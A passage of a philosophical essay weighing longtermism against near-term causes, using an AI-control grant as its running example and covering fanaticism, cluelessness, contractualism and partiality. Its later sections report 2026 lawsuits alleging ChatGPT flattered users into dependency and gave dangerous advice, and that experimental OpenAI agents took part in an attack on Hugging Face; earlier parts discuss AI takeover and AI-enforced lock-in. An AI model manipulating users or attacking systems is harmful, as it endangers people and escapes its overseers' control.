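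In the blog post *Epistemics (Part 10)*, Thorstad (2025) replied that 1% is a high probability for the hypothesis longtermists need. In its strong form, the hypothesis holds that risk is very high today, will fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and will then stay low without exception for perhaps a million years or longer. There are countless detailed stories about the far future, and most must be very improbable because they can't all be true. Thorstad thinks a story needs evidence before it gets even a probability of one in 100,000. At that probability, the example would add only eight lives to the control project's total.

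Chappell answered in the comments that his numbers were illustrations and that he had been explaining how expected value works. The remaining disagreement is about how likely lasting safety is. Thorstad compares the hypothesis to the idea that everyone in the future will have to listen to Christmas carols forever, but the comparison is unfair. People strongly want to avoid dying in disasters, and they will have more means of preventing them, so some chance of lasting safety is much more plausible than endless carols. *Extinction risk and longtermism* puts the chance that something will ensure humanity's long-term survival at 5% or 10%.

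His demand for evidence is more persuasive when it concerns the words "without exception". If the risk returned to 20% for one century in every fifty, the cut in the example would be worth about 4v rather than 160v. A 1% probability seems reasonable for a future that is mostly safe, but it is a much stronger claim that there would be no relapses for a million years. Estimates such as 10²⁴ lives also depend on space settlement or digital minds, which lowers the probability further. How much weight such small probabilities deserve is a separate question.

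### Making the future better rather than longer

People can also help the far future by improving the lives in it. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series of essays from the research group Forethought, gives this roughly the same priority as survival. If civilization has an 80% chance of surviving and would then achieve a tenth of its potential value, as in the figures quoted earlier, achieving the full potential would gain 36 times as much as guaranteeing survival. Raising the value of a surviving civilization from 10% to 12.5% of its potential would do as much good as guaranteeing survival.

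Thorstad's models give a similar result. At a risk of 20%, making every century 10% better is worth 0.4v in the simple model and about 640v in the time of perils example. Both figures are four times the value of cutting this century's risk by 10%. But high risk also limits the value of making every century better, because a civilization that survives only a few centuries has little time to benefit. The comparison also assumes that an improvement made now would last as long as humanity does, but the effects of most reforms fade.

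MacAskill takes up this objection in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He first questions whether extinction is as special as longtermists have supposed. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilization. If none did, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe. If these replacements would be as good as humanity on average, preventing extinction is worth about 75% less than it seems. An AI takeover would probably also leave a civilization, run by machines. A longtermist who calls that outcome bad for the far future has to judge that the machines' civilization would be worse than ours. Anyone willing to make that judgment has little reason not to compare different futures under human control as well.

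MacAskill then looks for changes that could last. Lock-in occurs when an event greatly reduces the uncertainty about some feature of the world's long-run future. Past rulers couldn't lock in their values because they died and couldn't choose what their successors would believe. Advanced AI might remove both limits. MacAskill adds that a lasting AI regime of the kind he and Greaves described could keep the original version of its ruling AI system and use it to check whether the goals of later versions had drifted. In one of his examples, Stalin makes digital copies of his own mind and fills the government and army with them.

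These regimes need not be permanent from the start. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill describes how rulers who secure their power for a short time could use that time to secure it for longer. He expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in the future's value, mostly through causes other than extinction or AI takeover. This is a personal estimate, and he isn't confident that the mechanisms he describes will ever exist. But if AI could enforce safety rules for a million years, it could probably also enforce a dictator's wishes for that long, so the best reason to expect lasting safety after the time of perils is also a reason to worry about who controls the AI.

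MacAskill would rather aim for what he calls viatopia than lock in a particular vision of utopia. In viatopia, existential risk is very low, many futures are still open, and people make major decisions after careful reflection. He suggests preventing AI-backed autocracy, making early commitments about space explicitly temporary, and slowing the most rapid phase of AI progress. He thinks the strongest argument against his approach is that such things are hard to achieve. The approach would also change how the foundation judges its control project. A method that makes AI obey its owners could prevent an AI takeover and still help one of them rule forever, so MacAskill wants advanced AI to have good values of its own as well as to accept correction.

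## Tiny probabilities and unforeseeable effects

Much of the case for longtermism rests on multiplying a small probability by a very large number of lives. Suppose you can either save 1,000 people for certain or take a gamble that has a 10⁻²⁰ chance of saving 10²⁴ people and otherwise saves nobody. The gamble saves 10,000 people in expectation, so someone who maximizes expected value will take it and let the 1,000 die. If you had taken this gamble once a second since the Big Bang, you would have had about a 0.4% chance of winning even once.

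Fanaticism is the view that a chance of a good enough outcome is better than a certain good, no matter how small the chance or how large the certain good. Maximizing expected value leads to fanaticism if there is no limit to how good an outcome can be, but a person can accept fanaticism without accepting that we should always maximize expected value. A critic who rejects fanaticism can accept all of Greaves and MacAskill's estimates and still deny that anyone should act on them.

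### Why the gamble is hard to refuse

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine that you are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each swap makes the prize ten times as large and its probability only 0.1% lower, so each seems worth making. After 50,000 swaps, your chance of an unimaginably long life is less than one in 10²¹, and you die that night.

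Any view about such choices must therefore be reckless, timid or non-transitive. On a reckless view, which is nearly the same as a fanatical one, every swap in the series is worth making. On a timid view, at least one is not, which means that no increase in the prize, however large, could make up for a slight fall in its probability. On a non-transitive view, A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to give up transitivity, so they concentrate on the drawbacks of recklessness and timidity.

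A timid view makes our choices depend on things we can't affect. Suppose one project has a 10% chance of creating a vast number of happy lives, and another has a one in a hundred trillion chance of creating far fewer. The first is obviously better. Now suppose that, in exactly the circumstances in which the first project would succeed, a distant galaxy will contain that smaller number of happy lives whatever we do. If we choose the second project, the chance that the universe contains the smaller number is very slightly above 10%. If we choose the first, the chance that it contains the vast number is 10%. For some numbers like these, a timid view implies that the first project is no better than the second.

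Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, similarly objects that if we reject fanaticism, the best thing to do today can depend on how well life went in ancient Egypt. He also argues from scale. Suppose you would save the 1,000 people rather than accept a 10⁻²⁰ chance of any prize, however large. You might still accept the gamble if the stakes were small enough, for example if the alternative was to save one person or spare someone a minute's headache. In that case, your ranking changes when every stake grows by the same factor. If you would never accept it, there must be two probabilities between 10⁻²⁰ and 1, as close together as you like, such that no benefit at the lower probability is better than the most trivial benefit at the higher one.

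Many people will still find the gamble absurd. Wilkinson thinks intuitions about small probabilities deserve little trust, and he cites a study in which jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a one in 100 chance of being a false match as when the chance was one in a million.

But fanaticism also has serious problems. In the St Petersburg game, you toss a coin until it lands heads, and if that takes n tosses, you win 2ⁿ happy lives. The expected number of lives is infinite, so playing the game is better than any prize you could win. Whatever you win, you should want to give it back and play again. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless view has a problem like this unless it gives up an even more basic principle. Given weak assumptions, a reckless view also ranks any chance of an infinite good above every finite good. In Wilkinson's own example, a donor lets someone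 die of malaria to fund research with perhaps a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Finite estimates such as 10²⁴ would matter little to a longtermist who reasoned this way.

The same game weakens the argument from distant galaxies, which assumes that uncertainty about places we can't affect should never change how we rank our options. *Tiny probabilities of great value*, an introduction to the debate, compares two planets that each play the St Petersburg game with two that each play a worse version, which pays one life fewer in every case. The assumption implies that we should prefer the better pair. But we can link the worse games so that whenever one planet gets a single life, the other gets twice the standard prize minus one. Each planet still has the usual odds for the worse game, yet together they always receive two standard prizes. A fanatic can limit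 the assumption to gambles with finitely many outcomes, but then it looks less obviously true.

### Ignoring small probabilities or capping value

The simplest way to refuse the gamble is to treat very improbable outcomes as if they could not happen. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* discusses this option for donors. Smith (2014), in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?*, argues that a rational person need not consider outcomes of arbitrarily low probability. As Wilkinson explains it, real people can't be perfectly precise, so if they may ignore an outcome whose probability is zero, they may also ignore one whose probability is close enough to zero. Wilkinson replies that the same tolerance would apply to the new threshold, and then to the next, until we could ignore everything. He also thinks Smith prefers a version in which the threshold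 can fall below the least likely outcome of any gamble with finitely many outcomes. That version would not rule out the 10⁻²⁰ gamble.

The philosopher Bradley Monton argues that life is too short to justify gambling on tiny probabilities. Maximizing expected value works well if you face the same choice often enough, but nobody lives long enough to expect to win a gamble with a 10⁻²⁰ chance of success. Wilkinson finds this more convincing for choices about one's own life than for ethics, which is concerned with how the world goes and involves many people's choices. Even so, ten billion people would each have to take the gamble ten billion times to win once on average. Wilkinson can reply that the universe plausibly contains infinitely many decision-makers, but that is a lot to rely on when 1,000 people are about to die.

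A fixed threshold also has technical problems. Any outcome becomes improbable if you describe it in enough detail, so a rule to ignore improbable outcomes could require ignoring all of them. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring only the best and worst outcomes of each option, up to a chosen probability. But then a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives just below the threshold is no better than a chance of creating one life just above it. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of the rule leads either to similarly fanatical verdicts or to circular preferences. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that people who ignore improbable dangers will be indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one.

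Another way out is to put an upper limit on value, so that 10²⁴ lives are hardly better than 10¹². Suppose that a coin toss gives you 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails, and that 10¹⁰ years is very close to the limit. You should then refuse to add one second to the misery even if heads would bring 10⁸⁰ happy years instead. A limit can also still favor acting on remote possibilities. If the world's history has been wonderful, value is near the limit, and a modest benefit to everyone alive adds almost nothing. It could then be better to choose an action that helps only a few people, and only in the unlikely case that historians have covered up a terrible past.

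Every position has drawbacks like these, so saving the 1,000 people is not obviously irrational. The example alone doesn't refute expected value reasoning either.

### Whether work on AI is a gamble of this kind

The total risk from AI is not tiny on most of the estimates that worry people. The surveys that Greaves and MacAskill cite put it at 1–10%, and Christiano's estimate is far higher. A treaty that cut the risk from 5% to 4% would have a one in 100 chance of preventing a catastrophe, and people buy insurance against much less likely events.

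The foundation's $1 million has a much smaller effect, lowering the risk by one in a hundred million on Greaves and MacAskill's figures. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed ignoring any probability below one in 10,000, which would rule out the control project. Monton's own threshold, about one in two quadrillion, is low enough to leave the project in consideration. Under Buffon's rule, the donor would also ignore the 80 people now alive whom the project saves in expectation, so the rule counts against preventing catastrophes even for someone with no interest in future generations.

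But it would be strange to judge each donor's effect in isolation. Suppose the threshold is one in a million and a thousand foundations each have $1 million to give. Each would ignore its own effect, and nobody would fund the work. Yet a single foundation with $1 billion would lower the risk by one in 100,000, so it should fund the same projects. Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that we should consider the larger series of choices that each choice belongs to, and that all but the most risk-averse people would want that series to maximize expected value. This argument applies better to AI safety than to the 10⁻²⁰ gamble, because a thousand such gambles together would still have only a 10⁻¹⁷ chance of success.

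Pooling donors doesn't remove every small probability. The figure of 10¹⁴ future lives came from a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts a billion years, and extra donors don't make that more likely. The probability that $1 billion both prevents a catastrophe and secures such a future is therefore one in a hundred million. Petra Kosonen argues in *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* that longtermism holds even if we discount small probabilities. That seems right for thresholds as low as Monton's, but a donor with a higher threshold could support AI safety for the sake of people alive now while disregarding the far-future figures.

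### When nobody can tell whether an act helps

All of these calculations assume that the control project lowers the risk. In 2000, the philosopher James Lenman argued that we have almost no idea what the overall consequences of our actions will be. He imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, which leads, many generations later, to the birth of Hitler. Because almost anything we do affects who is later born, the effects we can foresee are a tiny part of the total. If the right act is the one with the best consequences overall, it seems we can never know which act is right.

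Greaves replied in a 2016 paper, *Cluelessness*, that many of these cases are harmless. If you help someone across the road, you might delay a driver and so cause the birth of a tyrant, but walking past might do the same, and you have no reason to think either is more likely to. The possible effects therefore cancel out in expectation. She calls this simple cluelessness. In complex cluelessness, the effects don't cancel out this way, because there are real reasons to expect good effects and other reasons to expect bad ones, and we don't know how to weigh them. For example, saving children from malaria might change the size of the population, and a larger population might bring more inventions or put more strain on natural resources.

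Research on AI safety is an example of complex cluelessness. Christiano and others developed training on human ratings partly to make AI systems do what people want when nobody can write the goal down precisely. The technique also made chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT useful enough to sell. Critics say this attracted investment, intensified the race between companies and left less time to prepare for more dangerous systems. In a 2023 essay, Christiano defended the work, arguing that companies would soon have found something similar. He also thought holding back would have let capabilities build up unnoticed and appear more suddenly later.

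Some invented figures show how easily the technique's overall effect could change between good and bad. Suppose it lowers the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 9.5% but brings superintelligence forward by a year. It then does good overall only if the lost year of preparation would have cut the risk by less than half a percentage point. People could disagree about that even if they agreed about everything the technique has done so far. The foundation's control project has the same problem, because a company that thought it had a reliable method of control might launch a superintelligence it would otherwise have held back.

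Someone who insists on precise probabilities can still calculate whether the control project is worth funding. Suppose it is equally likely to lower the risk by one in a hundred million or to raise it by one in five hundred million. With 10¹⁴ future lives at stake, it either saves a million lives in expectation or loses 200,000, for an average gain of 400,000. In *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021), Mogensen considers people whose evidence doesn't justify a single probability such as 50%. Their beliefs may be better represented by a range of probabilities, and on one plausible rule they must prefer an option only if it does better on every probability in the range. If the foundation can't rule out that the project is almost certainly harmful or almost certainly helpful, the rule permits it to choose either the project or bednets, even if bednets would save another hundred people.

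Greaves and MacAskill consider several versions of this objection, including imprecise probabilities, possibilities that nobody has thought of and a dislike of unknown odds. Thornley reports that they think none of these defeats their argument. The objection is strongest when the range of probabilities is wide, but general uncertainty about the future isn't enough to justify a wide range. For safety research that also speeds up AI, a wide range seems justified because informed people give specific reasons on both sides.

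### Effects that fade with time

Even if an act is clearly helpful at first, later events may cancel its effects. Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* models this by comparing two uses of a $1 million grant. Spending it on global health buys about 10,000 years of healthy life. Spending it on reducing existential risk slightly raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years, and the model counts only the benefits after that.

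The benefit lasts until something makes it irrelevant. A later catastrophe could destroy humanity anyway. If humanity had died out, another species might have evolved to replace us, or aliens might have settled our part of the universe. Tarsney assumes that such events happen at a constant average rate r. The expected value of the grant is then:

p × ∫ (vₑ + vₛ × n(t)) × e⁻ʳᵗ dt

Here p is the increase in the chance of surviving the thousand years, vₑ is the value of a year of civilization on Earth, and vₛ is the value of a year of civilization around another star. The number of stars settled by year t is n(t), and e⁻ʳᵗ is the chance that nothing has cancelled the benefit by then.

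Tarsney chooses most of his figures to be unfavorable to longtermism. He assumes that if all of humanity spent a thousand years working only on survival, its chance of surviving those years would rise by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that work, so p is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He also assumes that Earth supports six billion people. In the version with space settlement, humanity spreads at the speed given earlier, and the average star supports 300 million people. The table shows how many times as much good the grant does if spent on reducing existential risk rather than on global health.

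| Cancelling events per year (r) | Humanity settles space | Humanity stays on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 in a million | 47 million | 0.01 |
| 1 in 100 million | 450 billion | 1.2 |

With space settlement, reducing existential risk is the better option if r is below 0.000135 a year, the threshold of about 1.3% a century mentioned earlier. Without it, r must be below 0.000000012, or about one event every 83 million years. That is extremely demanding, since another intelligent species might evolve on Earth sooner. But the result depends heavily on the low value of p. If $1 million lowered the risk by one in ten billion, and civilization in the Solar System produced a hundred times as much value as it does today, reducing existential risk would be the better option whenever r was below 0.6% a year.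 The foundation's estimate of one in a hundred million is even more optimistic.

Tarsney doesn't think we should choose a single value for r. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that humanity settles space and, if it does, a one in 1,000 chance that r is one in a million or lower. This is enough to make reducing existential risk at least 47 times as good as improving global health. But nearly all of that value comes from a scenario with a probability of one in a million, and the grant has only a 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ chance of making a difference. Multiplying these gives a probability of 2 × 10⁻²⁰, about the same as the chance of saving 10²⁴ people in the original gamble. Anyone who would refuse the gamble could also reject this argument for longtermism.

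With more generous estimates, the grant might have a one in ten million chance of making a difference, and the favorable assumptions about space might each be more likely than not. Accepting the argument would then require far less willingness to act on tiny probabilities. Tarsney concludes that the problem of fading effects is serious but not fatal to longtermism. He also suggests that longtermists may have more reason to think in thousands or millions of years than in billions. If r is one in 100,000, nearly all the value arrives within the next one or two million years.

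### Whether near-term work escapes the problem

Longtermists reply to cluelessness partly by looking for states that last, such as extinction. The reply works quite well for asteroids, because finding one early has few side effects that could plausibly outweigh the benefit. It works less well for AI safety research, because people disagree about whether such research makes extinction more or less likely, and the fact that extinction is permanent makes that question more important without helping to answer it.

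Further research might help. In the example with equal chances of saving a million lives and losing 200,000, a foundation that could learn beforehand whether the project would help or harm would fund it only if it helped and otherwise buy bednets, raising the expected gain from 400,000 lives to about 500,000. The foundation could also favor projects with less effect on capabilities, or save its money until it knows more. But if Christiano is right about the dates, waiting is a poor plan, because the most important decisions might come before the research is finished. Slowing AI development would keep more options open than saving money would, but people also disagree about the long-run effects of a slowdown.

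Projects that help people now also have unknown long-run effects, even though donors can check whether a bednet reached a family or a chatbot stopped giving dangerous advice. Safer medical advice could make chatbots more popular, bring in more investment and speed up the arrival of superintelligence. But in making the advice safer, companies could also learn testing methods that they later use on more dangerous systems. If 10¹⁴ future lives are at stake, a change in extinction risk of one in 400 billion, in either direction, matters as much as the 250 lives that bednets would save.

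A donor who counts all effects equally can't use cluelessness as a reason to prefer near-term work, because Mogensen's argument applies to bednets as well. He doubts that such a donor must prefer the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets, to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. A donor could avoid this result by setting aside effects that nobody can assess and acting on the rest, which would favor bednets. But that rule needs its own justification, such as a special responsibility for harms we can foresee or for people we know we can help.

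## What is owed to people alive now

Even if the control project would do far more good than bednets, the foundation may have no duty to fund it. Suppose the director had already promised the money to the chatbot project, and its staff had left other jobs because of that promise. Breaking the promise might do more good, but most people would still think it wrong. Similarly, a borrower has to repay a bank even if a charity would make better use of the money, and a surgeon may not kill one patient to save two others. Most people also think they may keep some of their time and money for themselves, even when others need them more.

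So the claim that the future contains more value doesn't by itself mean that we ought to put the future first.

### The argument from high stakes

Deontic strong longtermism, as Greaves and MacAskill define it, concerns the most important decisions people face today. In these decisions, one ought to choose an option that is close to best for the far future and that does much more good there than in the near future. Their argument for this doesn't assume that the right act is always the one with the best results. In Thornley's version, we should choose one of the best options when three conditions hold:

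1. Its effects are much better than those of the alternatives.
2. The personal cost of choosing it is comparatively small.
3. Choosing it breaks no serious moral constraint.

This principle is fairly modest. It allows that a parent may always save their own child and that nobody may ever torture. It implies only that high enough stakes override weaker permissions and prohibitions. Few people agree with Kant that you should not lie even to save a friend's life, and in wartime people may have to give up luxuries, live apart from their families and risk their lives. The principle also resembles one that Peter Singer used in 1972 to argue for famine relief. So it does not itself favor the far future, which enters the argument only through the first condition.

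Whether that condition is met depends on the disputes about risk and probability. The control project is expected to save a million lives, far more than the 250 that bednets save. But if extinction risk stays at 20% a century forever, the project's expected total falls to 500, and a choice between saving 500 lives and saving 250 is not much like a wartime emergency. Someone can therefore accept the principle and deny that it applies.

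The second condition is easiest to meet when a donor has already decided how much to give, because switching charities then requires little sacrifice. It is harder to apply to how much a person or country should give in total. Greaves and MacAskill reply that even if morality sets an upper limit on sacrifice, rich societies are far below it. They are probably right, but this supports doing much more for the future than we do now, up to that limit, rather than putting the future first whatever the sacrifice.

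The conditions also leave out any claims that individual people have on the director. If the director funds the control project, about 250 people whom bednets would have saved will die. Their deaths are not a personal sacrifice for the director, and failing to give someone a bednet doesn't normally count as harming them. These deaths therefore count only in the first condition, as part of a total that a million future lives easily outweighs. A critic might say that each of the 250 has a claim on the director that no total can cancel.

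Another doubt is whether benefits to people who don't yet exist create duties at all. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen uses the non-identity problem to challenge the step from axiological to deontic longtermism. Greaves and MacAskill answer that governments clearly ought to fight climate change, although most of the expected damage will fall on people not yet born and any climate policy will change who those people are. This is a good reason to think we have duties to make future lives better, whoever lives them, but it doesn't show that we have a duty to ensure that more people live. The climate comparison therefore supports work against a lasting AI tyranny more than work against extinction.

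A longtermist could also argue without appealing to duty. The essay *In defense of stakes sensitivity* argues that good people want to act well, not merely meet their obligations, so the reasons to do the most good can settle what the director should do even without a duty. This reply works if the director is free to choose either grant, but not if funding the control project would wrong somebody.

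### Harming some people for the benefit of others

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in their own state's courts. Their main charge, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), is that the company called its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children. They allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions, and assisted with or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also allege that OpenAI used flattery and imitation of human feeling to make users dependent on it. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had introduced parental controls and other protections for young users, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

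Lawyers filed four more suits for individual plaintiffs on the same day. Florida had sued OpenAI and its CEO in June, and its complaint cites Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.

If the allegations are true, OpenAI exposed particular people to serious harm and misled them about it. It could not answer their families by saying that its research might one day benefit 10¹⁴ people. On most accounts of rights, a person's claim not to be deceived or endangered doesn't disappear because others would gain. This constraint restricts how anyone may pursue a better future, but it doesn't stop a donor from choosing the future over the present. The foundation built no chatbot and deceived nobody, so the constraint doesn't prevent it from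 funding the control project.

Greaves and MacAskill accept such limits. They think their argument would not have justified the guillotine even if the French Revolution had good long-term effects. In their view, serious constraints are absolute or nearly so, or at least higher expected value alone does not justify breaking them. They add that there is almost always another way to achieve a similar amount of long-term good, and that France could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror.

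The second of these reasons is a generalization about history, and a ruler who believed that only a massacre could prevent extinction would reject it. The first is hard to reconcile with the appeal to high stakes. Many philosophers think that even a serious constraint can be overridden above some threshold, so it might be permissible to kill one innocent person to save a million. But on the figures used so far, a $1 million grant saves a million lives in expectation, and with 10²⁴ future lives it would save 10¹⁶. Expected values of that size exceed any ordinary threshold. A longtermist who wants to rule out atrocities therefore has to treat some constraints as absolute, or deny that tiny chances of saving huge numbers count toward the threshold.

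Constraints can also protect future people. Parfit's lazy technician wrongs the people his nuclear waste kills two centuries later, much as he would wrong people by leaving it in a playground. Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, argues that distant future people already have a moral status as "expected persons" and so have at least some rights against us.

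The legal cases show how closely the two sets of claims can be connected. Idaho lists lost loved ones and cyberattacks alongside "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", in a passage quoted in Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Iowa brings a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Some of the states want courts to restrict the development of self-improving models unless the company can show the models are aligned with human values. Smalley (2026) reports in *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* that Texas sued on October 23 and asked for a court-appointed expert to approve new models.

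California followed in November with a suit over how OpenAI develops its models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes a July attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents allegedly took part over about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The complaint calls the attack entirely foreseeable. A duty not to run such tests carelessly is owed to people alive now, but people born later would also benefit if companies kept it.

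### Small chances for many people against one serious claim

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) sets out contractualism, the theory that an act is right if it fits principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object to a principle only because of what it would do to them, and we have to compare their objections one at a time, without adding up benefits across people. In Scanlon's example, a technician called Jones is receiving painful electric shocks in a television station during a World Cup match. The station can rescue him only by interrupting the broadcast for 15 minutes. The station should do so, however many people are watching, because no single viewer has as strong an objection as Jones.

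The philosopher Emma Curran applies this theory to longtermism in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*. She assumes that future people can have the same sort of complaints as people alive now, and sets the non-identity problem aside. She argues that the complaints of people alive now outweigh those of future people because we can do so little for each future person, not because future people matter less.

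In her main example, 100 million people each have a 1-in-20,000 risk of a fatal disease, which a cheap pill would remove. Arthur already has the disease and will almost certainly die without an expensive treatment. We can't afford both. The pill would save 5,000 lives in expectation, but it would lower each person's risk of death only slightly, while the treatment would almost certainly save Arthur.

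What a contractualist should do depends on when we assess the complaints. On the *ex ante* approach, we compare people's prospects before anyone knows who will fall ill. Arthur's claim is then far stronger than anyone else's, so we should treat him. On the *ex post* approach, we consider the people who will die, whoever they are. If the 100 million risks are independent, about 5,000 people will die without the pill, and their complaints are as serious as Arthur's. Contractualists can then save the larger number.

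Both approaches have some appeal. Curran imagines a million people of whom exactly one will die unless everyone takes a pill that causes nausea. Each would reasonably prefer a one-in-a-million risk of death to the nausea. Yet if nobody takes the pill, one person dies so that the others avoid feeling sick.

The *ex post* approach doesn't help most longtermist projects, because the risks they address are not independent. An asteroid hits or it doesn't, and an AI system escapes control or it doesn't. If the disease in Arthur's case would kill either all 100 million people or none of them, there is no outcome in which the pill saves 5,000. It gives each person a very weak complaint on either approach. The next table compares the lives that several measures save in expectation with the strength of each person's claim, judged *ex ante*. (It assumes that $1 million of bednets would cover 400,000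 people.)

| | Lives saved in expectation | Each person's claim, as a share of a certain death |
|---|---|---|
| Treating Arthur | 1 | Almost 100% |
| The pill | 5,000 | 0.005% |
| Bednets | 250 | 0.06% |
| The control project | 1 million, with 10¹⁴ future people | 0.000001% |
| A treaty that cuts the risk of an AI catastrophe from 5% to 4% | 80 million people now alive | 1% |

A larger future would raise the control project's figure in the middle column but not the one on the right, so the central premise of longtermism, that the future could be very large, has no effect here. Curran concludes that contractualists have no duty to fund most longtermist projects, and that it would often be wrong to do so when the money could meet a stronger claim.

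Greaves and MacAskill reply that tiny benefits to each person can create duties. A Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War could expect to make almost no difference to any other individual, as could a citizen deciding whether to vote. But staying home instead of voting doesn't save anyone's life. Greaves and MacAskill concede in a footnote that none of their examples involves giving up a chance to save many identified people. This concession is significant, but it applies only partly to bednets, since a donor can't identify in advance which 250 people the nets will save.

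A more serious problem for Curran's argument is that it also seems to rule out sensible public safety measures. Suppose a volcano has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing a city's 10 million people. An engineering project would remove the danger, but the same money could save Donald, a patient who is certain to die without treatment. The project would save 5,000 lives in expectation, and most people think a government should build it, but strict contractualism favors saving Donald on either approach.

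Curran's first answer is to judge whole programs. A government that protects enough places from enough disasters can be nearly certain of saving somebody, so the program is supported by *ex post* complaints as strong as Donald's. For risks like the volcano's, a program would need about 6,000 independent projects to have a 95% chance of saving at least one city. Curran admits that this answer doesn't help a program with only a 70% chance of success, and that it could justify a useless project by attaching it to a useful program.

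Her second answer is that the two kinds of project have low chances of success for different reasons. Engineers know how to make a building withstand earthquakes, but not when one will come. Over a long enough period, the building will probably save lives. She thinks the main difficulty with catastrophic risks is that we don't know how to control the far future, and waiting longer doesn't make success more likely. On this basis, contractualists can support some long-term projects, such as leaving money in trust for future people, if they are reliable and the benefit to each person is large enough.

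Curran's answers don't settle the case of a treaty on AI. The treaty would save an expected 80 million people alive now, so it can be defended without mentioning future generations. Yet on the strict *ex ante* approach, we should cure Arthur instead. Anyone who uses this approach to block longtermism has to accept much weaker protection for people alive today. How much weaker depends on the probability of the catastrophe. If the risk is 0.1%, the cautious figure that Greaves and MacAskill use, even removing it completely gives each person a claim only 0.1% as strong as that of someone facing certain death. If Christiano is right that the risk is close to 50%, a measure that halved it would give each person a claim about 25% as strong.

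Some philosophers soften Scanlon's rule by letting claims add up when they are close enough in strength to the claim they compete with. Many people's lost legs might then outweigh one death, but no number of headaches could. This softer rule might justify a measure that halves a 50% risk. It wouldn't justify the control project, because each individual claim there is a hundred-millionth the strength of Arthur's. Curran, in *Longtermism and aggregation*, and Karri Heikkinen, in a working paper, both find that longtermism conflicts with plausible limits on adding up benefits. Heikkinen advises longtermists to argue against such limits instead of trying to accommodate them. That seems the better strategy, given what the strict version of Scanlon's rule implies about volcanoes and treaties.

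None of this affects the axiological form of strong longtermism, which a contractualist can accept.

### People we share a life with

Other philosophers think much of what we owe people comes from our relationships with them. Samuel Scheffler has argued that part of valuing a relationship with someone is seeing their needs as giving you reasons that a stranger's needs don't. A mother who stayed at work on AI safety while her son was in danger from a chatbot's advice would be failing him, even if her work had higher expected value.

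This kind of partiality limits how much people must do under longtermism, but it gives the foundation little guidance. The director probably doesn't know the people who would receive bednets any better than people who will live in the year 3000. Partiality would favor bednets only if it extended to everyone alive now. Greaves and MacAskill cite Kieran Setiya and Mogensen for plausible models that give more weight to our contemporaries, but doubt that the extra weight would defeat their argument.

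Partiality toward people alive now can block longtermism only if we also doubt that the future will be large. The control project saves 80 people now alive and a million future people in expectation, so bednets are the better choice only if a living person counts for about 5,900 times as much as a future one. Few people would defend such a large ratio. If the risk of extinction stays at 20% a century, however, the project saves the same 80 people but only about 420 future people, and a ratio of two and a half is enough. People ordinarily think they may favor their fellow citizens by much more than that.

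Attachment can also be a reason to protect the future. In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), Scheffler argues that many of the things people value now depend on others living after them. Someone looking for a cure for cancer or keeping a musical tradition alive would see much less point in it if humanity were about to end. These reasons support preventing extinction without adding up the value of future lives. But, like Parfit's hopes for moral philosophy, they hardly grow stronger with the number of future lives, so they can't justify the overwhelming priority that strong longtermists give the far future.

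### Justice for people whom AI already harms

*AI and the Falling Sky* (2024), a paper by five bioethicists, objects to longtermist priorities on grounds of justice. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues summarize the paper in *Beyond the robot apocalypse*. They agree that the trillions of people who may live in the future count too, but they think ethics should start by ensuring that people living now can lead minimally good lives, and by correcting inequalities of wealth and power between countries. They list misinformation, loss of privacy, biased algorithms and the displacement of creative workers as harms that seem trivial only when compared with human extinction, and they think talk of extinction pushes such harms aside.

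Their remedy is to work directly with the communities that AI harms and give more weight to those communities' views and proposed solutions. This is persuasive advice for dealing with present harms. The parents of a teenager whom a chatbot hurt may know about failures that the company's tests missed, and they have a right to be heard on how to fix them. It is less clear that people suffering present harms should also decide how much to spend on preventing future ones, since a person born in 2150 or a future victim of a takeover can't be consulted.

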